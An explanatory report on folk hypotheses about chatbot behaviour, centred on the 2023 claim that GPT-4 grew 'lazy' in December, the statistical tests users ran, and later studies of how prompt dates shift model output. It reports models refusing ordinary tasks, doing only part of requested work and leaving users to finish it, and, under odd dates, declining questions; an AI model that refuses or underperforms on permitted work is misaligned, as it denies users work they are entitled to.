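# Folk hypotheses about chatbot misbehavior and what informal tests showed

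## What is a folk hypothesis about a chatbot, and what can an outsider test?

A folk hypothesis about a chatbot is a causal explanation of its behavior proposed by users who can't see inside the system. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text and then produce new text one small piece at a time. The companies that sell chatbots change them often and sometimes explain a change in two sentences. Many people can notice these changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit study of chatbot interfaces, cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's October 2025 figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. When the answers become short or strange, users compare notes online, propose reasons, and occasionally run tests.

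In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining things, whoever is explaining them, and notes that one researcher can hold both an informal and a technical account at once. The word is not meant as an insult here. A software engineer guessing at what went wrong inside another company's model is in much the same position as a student making the same guess.

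### Observation, cause, prediction

Take an invented complaint: "Since Tuesday the bot answers me in half as many words, because the company told it to be brief."

Suppose a user observes that a chatbot's answers have been half as long since Tuesday and claims the cause is a new instruction from the company. She can check the observation without any theory if she kept the old answers, and she may be wrong. Perhaps she asked easier questions this week. The prediction is often missing, as it is here, so somebody has to work it out. If the instruction is to blame, the same model should still write at the old length without it. If the answers stay short without the instruction, it is not the cause, or at least not the whole cause.

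A useful prediction must turn out differently if the proposed cause is wrong. "The answers will be short tomorrow too" would come true whether the company had added an instruction or swapped in a smaller model, so its success is not evidence for either explanation.

It also helps to separate the observation from the supposed cause, because the observation can be right even when the cause is wrong. In January 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber might have complained that the "Extended" setting, which gives the model more time to reason before it answers, had become less thorough, and blamed a deliberate cut. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that on January 10 the company deliberately lowered the thinking time of two other settings, because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, and lowered Extended by mistake in the same update. It restored Extended on February 4. By OpenAI's account,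 which is the only one an outsider has, the subscriber would have been right about the change but wrong that it was deliberate.

The term is adapted from "folk theory", which researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, borrowed from anthropology and cognitive science. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users about how the News Feed chose its posts and identified 10 folk theories. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, found four definitions of the term, which agree that the knowledge is informal but differ on how causal it has to be. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues argue that a theory is good enough for its holder if it helps them get what they want from the system, so accuracy is not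 the main reason people hold one. Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups about chatbots for *Into the black box* and found that laypeople built their theories from terms like "machine learning", their own chats and analogies with familiar objects. A folk hypothesis, as this report uses the term, is narrower than most of these theories because it names one cause for one behavior and can be tested. In *Everyday algorithm auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which ordinary users uncovered harmful behavior in systems they used daily, such as Twitter's automatic photo cropping, and described how those users went from noticing a problem to forming and testing hypotheses.

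### From the message to the answer

Several parts of a chatbot system shape its answers, and who can test a suspected cause depends on which part it is in.

The user's message goes first to the application, meaning the app or website and the company's software behind it. The application assembles the model's input, which includes the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps retrieved documents or stored notes about the user. Lin distinguishes these stores from the model itself, whose knowledge stays frozen during use. A user who believes that the bot learned something from last week's chat is probably seeing the effect of a note that the application saved and added to the input. The application may also run filters that block a message before it reaches the model or replace an answer before it reaches the user.

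The system prompt comes before the user's words. The developer or provider writes it, and the user normally never sees it. It can set the tone, forbid topics or describe tools. It often includes the current date, which gave rise to the "winter break" theory, reported by CIO Dive, that GPT-4 did less work because the date was in December.

The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the model and route requests to it. Routing matters because one product name can cover several models. In October 2025, OpenAI described a real-time router that sent sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a different model. Since March 2026, paying users who exceed their rate limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking have received responses from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead.

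Before the model processes text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. "Unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives a number for each one instead of its letters. Some tokens trigger abnormal output, and users call these glitch tokens.

The model's weights are the billions of numbers set by training. They stay fixed while people use the model, which rules out any theory that a particular model grows tired or picks up bad habits from its users over a week. The company can still replace the weights, or train them further on chosen examples or human ratings. Lin stresses that further training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge, so two variants of one model can behave quite differently.

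The weights do not produce an answer directly. They produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the system then picks one token, appends it and repeats the whole step. This picking is called sampling, and temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters it. If token i has the score s_i and the temperature is T, then

probability of token i = exp(s_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(s_j / T)

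Suppose the system is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. That rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. In principle, the figure approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. But identical requests can still get different answers at zero, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token scores higher when the scores are very close.

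A chatbot's words are chosen partly at random, and each choice affects the ones after it. Two people can therefore send the same question to the same model in the same minute and get answers of different length and quality. This makes a pair of screenshots very weak evidence that the model has changed.

### Three levels of access

Most users have only a chat app. Developers can pay for an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Some companies also publish a model's weights, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

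| Layer | Through a chat app | Through an API with snapshots | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The user sees the finished answer and can switch some features, such as memory | The tester writes most of this software | The tester writes all of it |
| System prompt | Hidden; the user can only add instructions of her own | The tester writes it, though the provider may add text | The tester writes every word |
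| Serving stack | Hidden; the company chooses the route | Hidden, but the tester requests a model by name | The tester runs it or picks who does |
| Tokenizer | Hidden; the user can only vary what she types | The tester sees token counts, and some providers publish the tokenizer | The tester can look up every token |
| Weights | Hidden, and replaceable under the same product name | Hidden, but fixed for each snapshot if the provider keeps its word | The tester can inspect, edit and retrain them |
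| Sampling | The user can only ask again | The tester can repeat a request thousands of times and, on some models, set the temperature | The tester sets everything and can read off the probability of each token |

A user with access only to the app can document that a chatbot's behavior changed, but can rarely tell which part of the system changed. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. On February 10, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time in the API as well, to give it a more measured tone, but did not say which part of the system it had changed. A user chatting over those three weeks would have seen the tone shift under the same product name, but could not have determined through any experiment in the app whether OpenAI had edited the system prompt or retrained the model.

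API users get around much of this with snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a model. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, the plain name "gpt-4" is an alias for the snapshot gpt-4-0613. A tester who wants to know exactly what she is testing should use the dated name. A copy of OpenAI's API reference on the site Apidog recommends that developers pin a version and run their own tests, because they should expect the same prompt to work differently from one snapshot to the next.

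One weakness of snapshots for this purpose is that they expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but the notice may be as short as two weeks for models with "preview" in the name. The GPT-4 Turbo preview of November 2023, gpt-4-1106-preview, appears on the list with two different shutdown dates, March 26 and October 23, 2026. After it shuts down, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat an old experiment on it, so readers will have to rely on what the original testers wrote down.

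The other weakness is that a snapshot tested through the API can behave differently from the app. The developer supplies her own system prompt, and the company's router and filters may differ or be absent. The available models can also vary, since OpenAI left the API unchanged when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Applying an API result to the app assumes that the system prompt, router and filters don't matter, but quite often they are what the complaint is about.

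When a model's weights are public, outsiders can test whether a behavior comes from the model or from filters around it. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that, in its official app, refuses questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989 or answers with the party line. DeepSeek's servers do run filters that interrupt or overwrite answers, but because the company published the weights, others could run the model without those filters. They found that part of the censorship is in the weights. Independent groups then retrained R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, which reduced the refusals and preserved its reasoning ability. With a closed model, an outsider can't cleanly separate the model's behavior from the effects of filters.

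Even so, access to a model's weights doesn't by itself explain its behavior. The weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody wrote them line by line, so they contain no instruction to read. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* makes this point to caution against expecting too much of transparency. Open weights do let outsiders run better kinds of experiments.

### Controlled comparisons, p-values and effect sizes

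The basic experiment at any level of access is a controlled comparison, in which the tester changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and measures the outcome many times both with and without the change.

If the instruction suspected of causing short answers is a mild one, "The user is busy," a tester can pick a snapshot and send it the same question 50 times with that line in the system prompt and 50 times without, then count the words in each answer. She should mix the two kinds of request in random order, because if she sent one batch in the morning and the other at night, any difference between those times could affect the result. She should also try several questions, because a change may affect only some of them. When users complained about GPT-4 in late 2023, OpenAI gave that as a reason such faults are hard to detect, CIO Dive reported.

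Suppose the answers average 400 words without the line and 380 with it. Sampling makes lengths vary anyway, so the 20-word gap could be luck. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least that large if the line made no difference. One way to compute it is to pool all 100 word counts, split them at random into two groups of 50, record the gap between their averages, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of splits with a gap of 20 words or more in either direction.

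The answer depends on how much the lengths vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single answer from the average. If the standard deviation is 100 words, the p-value here is about 0.32, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in nearly one experiment out of three. With 500 answers on each side and the same averages and standard deviation, the p-value falls to about 0.002. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that the line does nothing, so the p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is false.

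The gap was 20 words both times and only the amount of data changed, so a small p-value doesn't show whether a difference is big enough to matter. For that the tester needs the effect size, which is how large the difference is, often given in standard deviations. Here it is 20 divided by 100, or 0.2. If the lengths follow a bell curve, a random answer written without the line is longer than a random answer written with it about 56 times in 100. That is close to the 50 expected by chance, and no user would notice the difference.

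The user in the complaint, though, said that her answers had shrunk by half. A drop from 400 words to 200 is an effect of 2 standard deviations. At that size, an old answer is longer than a new one about 92 times in 100, which anyone would notice within a handful of chats. So the tester with her 1,000 answers could show convincingly that "The user is busy" shortens the output and still not explain the complaint, because the effect she found is a tenth of the size she needs. Even a large enough effect would show only that such a line can halve an answer. She couldn't use the API to find out whether the company added one on Tuesday.

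## Did GPT-4 slack off because it was December?

In November 2023, users of GPT-4, then the strongest model in ChatGPT, began to complain that it had grown lazy. They said it wrote only part of a program they had requested, or gave them instructions for a task they had wanted it to do. *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a secondhand summary by the Ximalaya Technology Team, reported that complaints of shorter code followed OpenAI's developer event on November 6. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that month that his informal tests suggested the complaint might be true. According to CIO Dive, he said the system still knew how to do the work but prompted users to do it themselves. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that others noticed outright refusals after Thanksgiving.

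On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback, had not updated the model since November 11, and had not made GPT-4 lazier on purpose. It called model behavior unpredictable and said it was looking into a fix. In another post, quoted by CIO Dive, the company said that training is not "a clean industrial process" and that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and how readily they refuse requests.

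Going by that remark, the November model may simply have been lazier than the one before it. But that wouldn't explain a change that began later, while the model stayed the same. One person who replied to OpenAI asked how a program could start behaving differently if nobody had changed anything. In another reply, someone suggested that if the chatbot receives the date and emulates people, it might be less useful in winter, because about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere.

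The winter break theory is more plausible than it sounds. The date in the system prompt changes automatically every day, even when the model's weights stay fixed, so the theory could be true even if OpenAI's statement was completely accurate. For it to be true, people would have to write shorter or less thorough text in December than at other times, and the model would have to have learned that difference and reproduce it on tasks unrelated to the season, such as coding. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and chief technology officer of the software company Databricks, told CIO Dive that training text from December might be less detailed than text from May, but he gave no measurements.

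Louise Matsakis of Semafor raised the possibility that lazier answers save OpenAI money. Outsiders had no way to investigate that, but anyone with API access could test the winter theory, which predicted that changing only the month in the system prompt would change the answers.

### 477 answers for May, 477 for December

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, ran that test on GPT-4 Turbo, the newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released as a preview in November. He wrote two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December. He sent the same request with each, a code completion task that required implementing machine learning without libraries (collections of ready-made code). He collected 477 completions for each month. Simon Willison, a software developer, copied Lynch's post to his blog.

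The May completions had an average length of 4,298 and the December ones 4,086. The Ximalaya Technology Team gives the unit as characters. Lynch ran a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter of the individual values, and reported a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month made no difference, a gap that large should occur less than once in four million experiments.

The gap is 212 characters, or about 5%, perhaps five lines of code. Assuming an ordinary two-sided t-test, the p-value and sample sizes imply a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters, so the gap is about a third of a standard deviation. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random May answer would be longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time.

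This was a good informal test. Lynch changed one thing, repeated the request hundreds of times and published numbers that other people could dispute, and some did. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. According to van der Watt's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023), Arawjo objected that Lynch's t-test was invalid because response lengths don't follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Arawjo ran a test meant for non-normal data, found no statistical difference in length, and concluded that there was no evidence of a seasonal disorder in ChatGPT. The Ximalaya Technology Team also describes a replication by an unnamed user of ChainForge, a program for comparing prompts. With 80 answers for each month, that user got a p-value of about 0.089, which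 did not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

None of this disproves Lynch's result. Eighty answers per month is about a sixth of his sample, and a test can fail to detect a difference that exists. (The next section covers the sample sizes and the dispute over the bell curve.) Zaharia told CIO Dive that the gap was small enough to be due to chance, but even a small gap can be very unlikely to arise by chance. If Lynch's t-test is valid, some unintended difference between the two batches would explain his numbers better than luck in sampling.

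Arawjo also thought the difference between May and December was too small for users to notice, SlashGear reported. That is right if every December answer shrank by 5%. But the average also falls by 5% if one answer in ten is half its normal length, and people would notice that. Lynch's two averages fit either case. They also leave out most of what users were unhappy about. One reply to OpenAI described a model that had become less creative, less willing to follow instructions and less able to stay in a role, and a character count reveals little about any of those changes.

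The timing doesn't fit well either. People were complaining in November, when the system prompt gave a November date. Americans also slow down around Thanksgiving, so the theory could extend to late November, but Lynch compared only May and December.

A deeper problem is that Lynch compared only two months. "December" and "May" differ in season, but also in spelling, token number, and the texts they appeared in. His 954 completions gave him a precise average length for each of two system prompts, but he still had only one winter prompt and one from the warmer half of the year. Ten thousand more completions would not have changed that. To interpret the difference he found, a reader needs to know how much a model's output changes between two dates when season isn't a factor. Two groups of researchers published measurements of this in 2026.

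### Every day of 2024 on nine other models

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the date that many systems add to the prompt makes test scores unreliable. It was not designed to test the winter hypothesis. The researchers put a line with the current date in the system prompts of nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and gpt-oss families, and ran the same tests for every day of 2024.

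They also removed the randomness, so any difference between the results for two dates came from the date. On multiple-choice questions, they read the answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. On longer tasks, they fixed the random numbers used in sampling and confirmed that repeating a run with the same date produced exactly the same text.

Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates of the year. The largest gap was 6 points, or 12 questions, for gpt-oss-120B on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the models solved step by step, the average gap was 7.8 points and the largest was 14.4. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the average gap was 4.8 points. These figures compare the two most extreme days of the year,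 so a typical pair of days would differ by less. Still, the date could change how the models ranked. Qwen3-Next came first on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, when the date was set to June 26, but second to gpt-oss-120B when it was set to June 27.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then calculated the correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and the date's position in the year for each of the 27 combinations of model and test. The median correlation was 0.02, on a scale where 1 would mean that accuracy rose steadily from January to December and −1 that it fell steadily.

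This is weaker evidence against the winter theory than it looks. Northern winter falls at both ends of the calendar year, so a model that did badly in January and December and well in June could show no overall trend. Comparing models with each other is more useful. If models had absorbed a winter slump from human writing, different models should do badly at the same time of year, since they presumably learned from similar web text. The researchers compared every pair of models on each multiple-choice test, and the 108 correlations centered on zero, ranging from −0.17 to 0.25. On a given date, two models were both above or both below their own yearly averages 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A date that was good for a model on one test also didn't tend to be good for the same model on another.

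So the nine models shared no seasonal pattern, at least in accuracy. But some models apparently did get better or worse on some test as the year went on, in no common direction. The 27 correlations with the date ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, and a correlation of 0.53 across a whole year of dates is hard to attribute to chance. Someone who had tested only one of those combinations of model and test could easily have concluded that performance was seasonal.

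An irrelevant date can change a model's answer largely because models are often close to undecided. On MMLU questions where the date changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer, the model gave its chosen letter an average probability of 42%, compared with 84% on questions where the answer never changed. When two options are almost equally likely, a small change anywhere in the input can reverse their order. Longer answers give the date more chances to have this effect. When the researchers had the same model reason step by step before choosing a letter, its accuracy depended more on the date.

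Other changes to the prompt can affect accuracy about as much as the date does. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six wordings of the system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant," with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, its accuracy varied as much as it had across the dates. Changing the user's stated location had an effect of similar size. When they left the date out, every model's accuracy on every multiple-choice test was within its range across the year's dates. The date added noise to the scores without making the models better or worse overall.

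All nine of those models have public weights. The researchers also tested a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, through the API from December 3 to 9, 2025. They left the system prompt empty because OpenAI's servers add the date automatically. Accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points over the week, and two runs for the same date always gave identical scores. The researchers attribute the variation to the date. That's reasonable, but this test was less tightly controlled than the rest of the study because they could not set the date themselves. Some other overnight change on OpenAI's servers could have produced the same pattern.

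### Which answers change, and how long they are

A model's overall accuracy can stay about the same even when many of its answers change, because it may lose some questions and gain others. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) therefore counted the individual answers. They ran six open models on 96 items from each of four tests, under nine dates between 2024 and 2026 that a real user might have had. They always took the most probable token, so randomness again could not explain any differences.

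The main measure is churn, the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when one condition changes. Between two of these dates, the median churn across 24 model-test pairs was 6.6%, and the highest was 23.7%. Accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 points because most switches canceled out.

One of the questions asked for the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 equals 0. With the date set to February 12, 2025, Llama-3.2-3B correctly found that x = 1 is a zero. With February 10, it made a mistake in the same calculation and answered that there were none. No theory about the seasons can explain a difference between dates two days apart. In general, moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of the items, about the same as the 4.2% that switched when Zahran and colleagues kept the date fixed and changed the batch size, the number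 of requests the hardware processes together.

The text and its length changed much more often than the correctness did. The change in length matters more here because Lynch measured length.

| Model | Average change in the length of an answer | Pairs of answers with different text | Items that switched between correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 27% | 68% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 81% | 9.5% |
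| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 68% | 6.3% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11% | 69% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 68% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5% | 38% | 2.7% |

These changes in length don't show that Lynch's 5% gap was unremarkable, because he measured a difference in mean length. Zahran and colleagues took the difference in word count between each question's answers under two dates, ignored whether the answer had grown or shrunk, and averaged the results. If one answer goes from 100 words to 120 and another from 120 to 100, each has changed by about 18%, but the mean length is 110 words on both dates. The table shows that a new date commonly makes individual answers longer or shorter, but not whether it changes the average length.

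One of their results resembles a winter effect. Zahran and colleagues measured how far each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 shifted a model's next-token probabilities from those at a baseline date. For the two Llama models, the month mattered most. January dates shifted the output of Llama-3.2-3B five times as much as its median date did, December dates shifted it about twice as much, and July dates shifted it the least.

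Two possible explanations don't involve the seasons. The baseline date was July 14, 2026, so January may stand out because it is the month farthest from July. Llama's built-in prompt also gives December 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, and the months with the largest shifts are the ones on either side of that cutoff. The researchers say they can't separate these explanations without repeating the measurement from a second baseline. The measurement also shows only how much the output changed, not whether it became shorter or worse. The pattern appeared only in Llama. The year mattered most for Mistral-Small and gpt-oss, and no part of the date stood out for SmolLM3.

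A strange enough date can make a model refuse to work. Zahran and colleagues searched all years from 0 to 9999 for the dates that disrupted each model most. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that it was January 17, 3846 lowered its accuracy on the MMLU questions by 36.5 percentage points. Of the 36 answers that went from right to wrong, 33 contained refusal language, and some included the objection that the model's knowledge ended in 2023 and the year was now 3846. This is close to the behavior the winter theory requires, which is declining a task because of the date. But the loss disappeared when the researchers tried July 14 of the same year, so the distant year alone was not enough to cause it. No date they scored between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model.

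### A real gap that isn't about winter

If each month's name pushed GPT-4 Turbo's average length slightly up or down, for no seasonal reason, a tester with enough completions would find a significant difference between almost any two months. December's completions would be shorter than May's about half the time, and a tester who got that result would have a tiny p-value and a ready seasonal explanation. Lynch's p-value is evidence that his two system prompts led to different average lengths, but it can't show why.

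The 2026 studies make this alternative believable, since every model in them reacted to date changes that had no plausible connection with the task, but they don't establish it for Lynch's case. Neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo or looked for a seasonal change in length. Both also removed the randomness from their runs, which can exaggerate the effect of a small change. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a tiny shift reverses their order, and a system that always takes the likelier one may then write a completely different answer. A system that samples, as Lynch's evidently did, will choose between them almost exactly as often as before, and an average over 477 answers will barely move. Nobody in this episode measured how far a meaningless change of date would shift the average length of GPT-4 Turbo's code.

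Lynch could have measured it by also comparing two months on the same side of the year, such as May and July. A gap of 200 characters between those two would have been strong evidence against winter as the cause. A fuller test would cover all twelve months and use several prompts. The theory would have real support if, on most prompts, the responses were short for December, January and February and long for the summer months. The original test cost about $28 a run, according to the Ximalaya Technology Team, so testing all twelve months would have cost a few hundred dollars per prompt.

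That experiment has to be run on the model people were complaining about, or at least on the closest model in the API, the GPT-4 Turbo preview that OpenAI is retiring in 2026.

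## What goes wrong statistically in crowd-run experiments?

Lynch's published figures are enough to work out how many answers anyone else would have needed to find the same gap again.

### How large did a replication have to be?

A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the gap's standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. Statisticians call the result t. With 477 answers for each month, a two-sided p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a t of about 5.21. The standard error also equals the standard deviation of single answers times √(2/n), where n is the number of answers per month. The earlier estimates of roughly 630 characters and a third of a standard deviation follow from this:

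standard error = 212 / 5.21 = 40.7 characters

standard deviation = 40.7 / √(2/477) ≈ 630 characters

effect size = 212 / 630 ≈ 0.34

These figures are approximate because Lynch gave his p-value only as an upper bound and the answers may have varied more in one month than in the other.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide for people who test language models, recommends calculating power in advance to decide whether a test is worth running. The ChainForge user who tried to repeat Lynch's experiment collected 80 answers per month, which gives a standard error of 630 × √(2/80), or about 100 characters. A p-value below 0.05 requires an observed gap of at least 1.975 standard errors, or 197 characters. If the true gap is 212 characters, the observed gap will follow a bell curve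 centered on 212 with a standard error of 100. The 197-character threshold is 0.15 standard errors below that center, and about 56% of the curve lies above it, so the power is about 56%.

The same steps give the power for other sample sizes:

| Answers per month | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap with p below 0.05 | Power if the true gap is 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 197 | 56% |
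| 120 | 81 | 160 | 74% |
| 240 | 58 | 113 | 96% |
| 477 | 41 | 80 | over 99% |

A post that reports a sample size of 240 could describe the second row or the third, depending on whether 240 is the total or the number per month.

With 80 answers per month, a tester would miss a real gap of 212 characters 44% of the time. If there were no gap, she would find none 95% of the time. A failed replication of this size is therefore weak evidence against Lynch's effect, because it is only about twice as likely if the effect doesn't exist as if it does.

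The exact p-value is more informative than the word "failed". The Ximalaya Technology Team put it at about 0.089, which corresponds to a t of 1.71 and, if the answers varied as much as Lynch's did, a gap of about 170 characters. The team's summary doesn't give the direction of the gap. If December's answers were shorter, a result like this is about four times as likely under a true gap of 212 characters as under no gap, so the failed replication mildly supports Lynch's claim. If they were longer, it is strong evidence against his claim.

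How strong Arawjo's null result is as evidence depends on his sample size. With 240 answers per month, he would have missed an effect of Lynch's size only about 4% of the time, so finding nothing would be good evidence that his setup had no effect that large. With 240 answers split between the two months, he would have missed it 26% of the time.

These calculations assume that the true gap is 212 characters. The 95% confidence interval around Lynch's estimate runs from about 132 to 292 characters; 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. If the true gap is 132, the power of a test with 80 answers per month drops to 26%. The calculations also assume that the replicator used Lynch's coding task, and a different task may have a different gap.

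### Answer lengths don't need to follow a bell curve

Arawjo's objection to the t-test was about the distribution of single answers, but the test compares averages. By the central limit theorem, as stated in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the average of many independent draws from one distribution is approximately normal whatever the shape of that distribution, provided its variance is finite.

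The number of samples needed for the central limit theorem to give a good approximation depends on the shape of the distribution. Bowyer and colleagues warn against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated models with known accuracy on tests of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, it did so 92.5% of the time. The intervals were less reliable on shorter tests, and they had zero width when a model got every question right or every question wrong.

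The objection that the data may not be normally distributed doesn't by itself overturn Lynch's result. Lynch had 477 answers on each side, and code lengths can't all cluster at 0 or 1 as right-or-wrong scores can. Moderate skew would hardly affect a t-test of that size. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, limits the probability of landing k or more standard errors from the expected value to at most 1/k². For 5.21 standard errors that is 3.7%, still under the usual 5% threshold (this treats the standard error as exactly known, which is nearly true with 954 answers). The reported p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ shouldn't be taken literally, though, because the far tail of a distribution is more sensitive to its shape than the middle.

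Using a test designed for non-normal data doesn't explain the disagreement either. The most common, the Mann-Whitney test, replaces each length with its rank. On normally distributed data, it needs only about 5% more answers than a t-test for the same power. It loses sensitivity if the gap comes from a few drastically shortened answers, because ranks don't reflect how short those answers are.

The theorem also requires independence, which got too little attention. Willison's copy of Lynch's post doesn't include the order in which Lynch sent his requests. If he sent all the May requests first, any change on OpenAI's servers between the batches could have produced a gap, and more answers per batch would only have made that gap look more certain.

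### One request, 954 answers

A larger problem is that Lynch used a single coding task. His p-value is evidence only about whether the line giving the month changes the length of answers to that task, but the winter theory is about GPT-4's work in general.

Suppose a tester uses k different requests and collects n answers per month for each. The effect of the month may differ from one request to another, and τ² is the variance of those true effects. The answers also vary at random, and σ² is the variance of the difference between one May answer and one December answer. Then

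variance of the average gap = τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. With a standard deviation of 630, σ² is 2 × 630², or about 794,000. Nobody knows τ for this case, and a test with one request can't estimate it, but suppose it is 200 characters:

| Requests | Answers per month for each request | Total answers | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 477 | 954 | 204 |
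| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 40 | 12 | 960 | 52 |
| 477 | 1 | 954 | 42 |

A gap of 212 characters would then be about one standard error from zero with one request, which is unremarkable, but about four standard errors from zero with 40 requests, at essentially the same cost.

There is good evidence that such request-to-request differences can be very large. Mollick, who had found the laziness complaints plausible in 2023, later helped run a much larger experiment on prompt wording. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the 198 GPQA science questions 100 times with each of two openings, "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question." Accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the openings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole set, the differences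 nearly canceled. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in most of its runs differed by 4 points (p = 0.065).

Someone who had tested only one of those two questions could have reported that politeness helps, or that it hurts, with a p-value many orders of magnitude smaller than Lynch's. Either result would have held for that question but been wrong as a general claim about the model.

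Many requests help less if they are near copies. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school math problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. When he repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When he drew ten variants from each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval, which treats all 100 problems as independent, was about equally wide in both cases, but it contained the true score 99% of the time in the first and 51% in the second. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, so taking 40 tasks from two projects, rather than at random, raised the standard deviation less, from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

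Miller found the same problem in ordinary tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping. His remedy, clustered standard errors, accounts for how strongly the scores within each group move together, but it needs a fair number of groups. The 477 answers to one request form a single group, so there is no other group to compare them with.

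### The missing control for wording

Lynch's test also didn't control for the effect of an irrelevant edit to the prompt. People tend to guess that effect from what would matter to another person, which is a poor guide to how language models respond.

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of 20 words, all of them "mango" or "peach". GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. Each condition had 500 trials, and the p-value for the difference was about 10⁻¹⁹. Keeping the question first but replacing the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy to 29.6%. A person counting words would probably not notice any of these changes.

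The usual margin of error for 500 trials at 48.2% is about 4 points either way. Ball and colleagues point out that this margin covers only the randomness the tester sampled, in their case the choice of lists. It leaves out everything held constant, such as the phrasing, so it is a lower limit on the real uncertainty. They call ignoring this the fixed-effect fallacy, after a problem psychologists identified in experiments with words. An experimenter who compares 20 nouns with 20 verbs can get a very reliable result about those 40 words and still be wrong about nouns and verbs in general.

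Testers can address this by comparing the suspected edit with many control edits that should have no effect under the theory, such as the same month in a different phrase, rather than relying on a single check such as May against July. Suppose a tester makes 19 control edits along with the suspected one and ranks all 20 by how much they shorten the answers. If the suspected edit is no different from the others, it has a one-in-20 chance of ranking first. Ranking first therefore gives a p-value of 0.05, which already accounts for the model's sensitivity to wording.

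### Too many tests, too many looks

Chance produces a p-value below 0.05 in one of every 20 tests where nothing is going on. A curious user may try ten months and ten holidays, or one month and 20 ways of scoring the answers. If the tests are independent and all the effects are zero, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests needs a p-value below 0.0025.

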